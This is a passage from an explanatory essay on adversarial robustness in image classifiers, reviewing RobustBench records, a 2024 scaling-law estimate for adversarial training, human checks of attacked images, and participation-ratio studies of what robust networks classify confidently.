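
Yudkowsky's limit applies to achievable amounts of computing power, and Christiano doesn't say how much is "enough". Both are right if removing the last squiggles is possible in principle but would take more computing power than anyone could obtain.

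In a 2024 essay, Davis tentatively sided with Christiano because the perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues made with robust networks also changed people's answers. But the essay also describes a less encouraging experiment by Gilmer and colleagues. They trained a network (without adversarial training) to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a space of many dimensions. After a million examples, it made no errors on 10 million test points. Yet most axes of the boundary it had learned were wrong, so the large amount of training data had made errors on the spheres too rare to find by chance but had not eliminated them.

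Fort, who helped build the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense, argues that adversarial training finds and corrects mistakes one by one, and that there are far too many possible images for this to work, especially with higher resolutions and more classes. A commenter on Davis's essay also suspected that the method was "merely patching symptoms". As the commenter pointed out, adversarial training assumes that an image keeps its label everywhere within the perturbation budget, but this is false for some images.

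### Robust accuracy since 2017

Robust accuracy shows how often an attack within the budget fails, though it does not measure artifacts. The main public record of it is RobustBench, a leaderboard that scores classifiers with AutoAttack and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular classifier. It excludes classifiers that use randomness, which often masks gradients without adding much robustness, so the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense would not qualify.

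The table shows some of the main steps on CIFAR-10, for L-infinity changes of up to 8 brightness levels. All rows except the first come from *RobustBench*, a list kept by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. The numbers in a network's name are its depth and width multiplier.

| Year | Network | Training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Larger network of Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% (20-step PGD) |
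| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | 53.1% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 and unlabeled photographs | 59.5% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 and extra photographs | 65.9% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 and generated images | 70.7% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 and generated images | 73.7% |

Other entries on the list help separate the effect of network size from the effect of data. Three networks from one 2021 study, all trained with generated images, scored 58.5%, 63.4% and 66.1%, from smallest to largest. In 2020, the WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.1% without the extra photographs and 65.9% with them. Christiano would have expected both improvements.

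Better training methods have also helped. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a ResNet-18 trained with a fast form of adversarial training reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than the larger 2017 network reached against a weaker attack. The method had previously collapsed in half of its runs, but a new safeguard prevented collapse in all four runs.

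The record has hardly changed since 2024. The 73.7% network still led the leaderboard in May 2026, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no model on it from after 2024. This could reflect fewer submissions as well as slower progress. Bunzel's highest value is 75.3%, for a network that RobustBench lists at 73.1%. The lower figure is safer because a single successful attack disproves a claim of robustness.

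On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, Bunzel reports a best value of only 44.8%, which fits Fort's worry about scaling. The best ImageNet classifier reaches 62.1%, but against an attack budget of 4 brightness levels instead of 8. The average accuracy of RobustBench's ImageNet entries on unaltered photographs rose from 62.6% in 2019, the first year with entries, to 77.4% in 2024. Reznik and colleagues found that higher scores do not necessarily bring a classifier closer to human vision.

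### What a scaling law predicts

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far more computing power could take the usual method on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images, as measured by FID. One of the formulas they fitted to the results is

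$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $L$ is the loss (here a mixture of the losses with and without an attack), $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The other letters are constants that they estimated from the training runs. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, a network with four times as many weights would have half as large a first term. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero, but $E$ remains.

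$E$ also depends on image quality. It was 0.56 for one of the better image generators and an estimated 0.48 for perfect images. With perfect images and $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, the predicted loss is 0.53, close to the floor of 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues converted the predicted losses into accuracies and found that robust accuracy would level off near 90%.

By one estimate, getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Adversarial training takes so much compute because it runs an attack within each training step. If running the network once on an image takes one unit of compute, an ordinary training step takes about three. An attack with ten PGD steps takes about 20, and the rest of the adversarial training step takes seven more, for a total of about 27.

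The formula also implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same total computation, beat it by almost one percentage point. The 73.7% network came from the same project and was trained with more computation.

These estimates partly support both sides of the 2018 argument. Adding capacity and data keeps helping, as Christiano expected, but the computing power required seems out of reach even for tiny pictures in ten classes, as Yudkowsky expected. The prediction is a long extrapolation, however, since the largest training run used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, about a billionth of the estimate for human-level performance. The estimate also assumes the training methods and network designs of 2024, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for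 more efficient ones.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A ceiling of 90% might mean that even an ideal robust classifier keeps some squiggles, or that some attacks change what an image shows. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the originals.

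On average, the people were 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. Their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5% if they labeled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, which implies that they got about 64% of the 2,629 right. GPT-4 got 44% right.

The researchers called an attacked image *valid* if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most raters chose the same wrong class, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else. The rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%, and estimated human accuracy would be 96.5%.

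The test was partly at fault, since 28% of the images that the network got wrong were no longer valid. The other 72% were valid, so the network reacted to perturbations that had not hidden the original object from people. Those perturbations may include pixel artifacts, although Bartoldson and colleagues did not examine which parts of them mattered. The rule for validity was also lenient, since an image passed if one person and GPT-4 both guessed the right label.

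The predicted ceiling is strikingly close to the human score, but the match is weak evidence. The human score comes from three people involved in the project, who looked at images made to fool one network. AutoAttack would produce different images against a more robust network, perhaps with a larger share of invalid ones. No one made images to fool the people, so their 90% score doesn't show how robust human vision is. The network also misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images without any attack, and some of those may be hard for people too.

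In preliminary results, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the attacks used in training also produce invalid images. If a perturbed image of a horse looks like a deer, the min-max objective still penalizes the network for classifying it as a deer. More capacity would help the network fit such labels, but wouldn't make it classify images more as people do. RobustBench hasn't adopted the correction and still lists the network at 73.71%, the figure based on the original labels.

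### Robustness that does not carry over to new images

Part of the shortfall arises because networks are less robust on new images than on training images. Schmidt and colleagues found a large gap of this kind on CIFAR-10. In a related problem called *robust overfitting*, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising as adversarial training continues, while accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls.

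In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation for the gap. Adversarial training builds a protected region around each training image. To fit all these regions, the decision boundary has to become more complicated, which leaves small, fragmented areas between the regions. A new image that falls into one of these areas can be misclassified, either as it is or after a very small change.

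Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out training images close to the decision boundary, where an attack could change the network's prediction with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Using much weaker perturbations on these images during training, or none, hardly changed the network's robustness, but doing the same to the other images made it much less robust. The researchers conclude that full-strength perturbations near the boundary mostly add noise to training. The result fits their explanation, though it doesn't show that the fragmented areas exist.

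Researchers usually deal with robust overfitting by measuring robust accuracy on held-out images throughout training and keeping the best version of the network. They can also train on generated images. In the runs behind the scaling law, the networks saw almost every image only once, so they had little chance to memorize them. Overfitting still began sooner when the generated images were of low quality. But the fitted formula predicts a limit on robustness even with unlimited perfect images, so overfitting to a small dataset cannot explain all of the shortfall in robustness.

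If overfitting causes some of the artifacts, attacks on test images should reveal more of them than equally strong attacks on training images, and the difference should grow late in training. An artifact that looks the same on test and training images must have another cause.

### How much noise a robust classifier accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli studied many robust classifiers at once in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026). They wanted to know how varied the images are that a network confidently assigns to one class. For each class $c$, they defined a *perceptual manifold*, the set of all possible images $x$ to which the network gives the class a probability above 0.9:

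$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

$D$ is the number of color values in an image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To draw a sample from this set, they started with uniform random noise and followed the gradient to raise the probability of the class. They clipped the values to between 0 and 1 after every step and stopped as soon as the probability passed 0.9. They repeated this up to a million times.

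They then measured the spread of the samples. The standard method for this finds the independent directions in which the samples vary and the variance $\lambda_j$ along each one. The *participation ratio* turns these variances into an effective number of dimensions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

With three equal variances of 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, because one direction has most of the variance. If all the variation lies in one direction, the ratio is 1.

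The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard WideResNet-28-10, compared with about 10 for CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class. Across 18 networks from RobustBench, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose. The most robust networks averaged about 250, still about 25 times the figure for photographs.

They also showed samples from four of the networks. The table gives the participation ratios reported for particular classes, except in the first row, which gives an approximate figure for all classes.

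| Robust accuracy | Network | Participation ratio | Recognizable samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | WideResNet-28-10, standard | About 3,060 | None |
| 43.2% | PreActResNet-18 | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | None |
| 60.0% | WideResNet-28-10 | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | Dog, horse |
| 71.1% | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | Horse, dog, deer |

A network can thus classify 43% of attacked photographs correctly and still confidently classify what looks like static as a dog. Even when a network got 71% right, the recognizable samples came only from the classes with the lowest participation ratios. The researchers themselves judged which samples were recognizable.

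The trend also appeared on ImageNet, where a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Samples from the more robust ImageNet networks began to show textures and parts of objects. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, requiring a given similarity between image and caption instead of a given probability. The samples looked like noise and had about the same participation ratio whether the caption described a bedroom or was a string of random letters.

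These results, from Fort's own later work, are some of the better evidence against his earlier fear that adversarial training only patches individual failures. The largest perturbation the training budget allows, a change of 8 levels in every color value, has a squared L2 norm of about 3. For the networks with the lowest participation ratios, the samples ended up at a squared distance of about 600 from their starting noise. Training had covered only small neighborhoods around photographs, yet it changed how the networks respond to images that are nothing like photographs.

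### Does the sampling method inflate the measure?

The participation ratio of the samples depends on where the search begins. Uniform noise has a variance of 1/12 in every direction, so its participation ratio is 3,072. A standard network reaches 90% confidence after a very small change to the noise, so its samples are still mostly noise, and their variances cluster around 0.1, close to 1/12. The standard network's participation ratio of 3,060 therefore shows that almost any noise image needs only a small change to become a confident "cat". It doesn't independently show how varied the images the network accepts are.

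Salvatore and colleagues checked whether the starting point mattered by starting from photographs of other classes instead of noise. The distances to the manifold were slightly shorter than those measured from noise and correlated strongly with them. But they report this check only for distance, and dimension could behave differently. A standard network needs so small a change to the image that samples starting from photographs would stay close to those photographs, whose participation ratio is about 10. The dimension measured for the standard network might then be as low as for the robust ones, or lower.

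Stopping the search at 90% confidence also affects the results. The search halts at the edge of the set, so each sample keeps about as much of its starting noise as the threshold allows. The threshold is harder to reach for robust networks, which are typically only 60% to 70% confident about test photographs that they classify correctly, while standard networks often exceed 95%. At 90%, a robust network's manifold therefore leaves out many ordinary photographs of the class, and the search has to change the noise more to reach it. Some of the drop in participation ratio may come from this difference in confidence. Setting each network's threshold at its typical confidence on photographs would make the comparison fairer.

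The participation ratio can fall without any reduction in grain. Suppose the search leaves all the starting noise in place and adds large variations in ten directions, each with a variance of 25. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the participation ratio drops from 3,072 to about 41, although every pixel is as noisy as before. The ratio mostly reflects the directions with the largest variance, so faint grain hardly affects it.

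Two other measurements in the paper suggest that some grain disappears. In the more robust networks, the samples' variances spread over a wider range and shrink in some directions, though much less than they do in photographs. Samples from standard networks have equal power at all frequencies, like white noise. Those from robust networks have relatively less power at high frequencies, which brings them closer to photographs but doesn't fully match them. The relative drop could partly come from added low-frequency content, since all the samples have more total power than photographs.

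The number of samples is a smaller concern, because the participation ratio on CIFAR-10 had leveled off by a million samples. A second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbors, was also lower for robust networks, at about 150 for the most robust ones compared with at least 500 for the standard network. This second measure is useful because the participation ratio can overstate the dimension of a curved set. A circle, for example, has a participation ratio of 2, although a point on it can move in only one dimension. But the neighbor-based estimates were still rising at a million samples, so they are only lower bounds.

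### From a correlation to a requirement

What Salvatore and colleagues measured is a correlation across existing networks. They go further and propose that robustness cannot be achieved unless networks' manifolds become about as low-dimensional as people's. Their argument is geometric. If a set extends in nearly every direction, any image is likely to be close to it, so a small perturbation can reach it. They worked this out for a simplified manifold, a filled ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$. The expected squared distance from a random image is about

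$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's average radius. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 in mean square, so each of these directions adds 1/6. With $D$ at 3,072, the first term is 510 for a 12-dimensional ellipsoid and only 2 for one with 3,060 dimensions. The second term applies when the ellipsoid is too small to reach the image in its own directions.

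This makes a link between dimension and fragility plausible, but it doesn't establish which causes which. Adversarial training pushes the boundaries of other classes away from each photograph, and a lower participation ratio could be a by-product, since none of the networks had been trained to reduce it. The networks also differed in size, training images and method, and any of these differences could affect both robustness and the spread of the samples. The attacks used to measure robust accuracy need only change the top answer, whereas a sample had to reach 90% confidence.

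The requirement also depends on what "dimension" means. A perfectly robust classifier must classify every allowed perturbation of every dog photograph as "dog", and those perturbations extend a tiny amount in all 3,072 directions. The set of images it classifies as "dog" would therefore still have 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense. Only its effective dimension could fall to about 10, meaning that nearly all the variation in the set would be in about 10 directions.

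An experiment could test the causal claim by training a network to have a low participation ratio without showing it any perturbed images, then attacking it. The networks behind the 2024 scaling law would be well suited to testing whether scale alone reduces the noise. They share a design and training method and differ only in size and training images, so measuring their noise samples and the artifacts in their perturbations would avoid most of the differences among the 18 networks.
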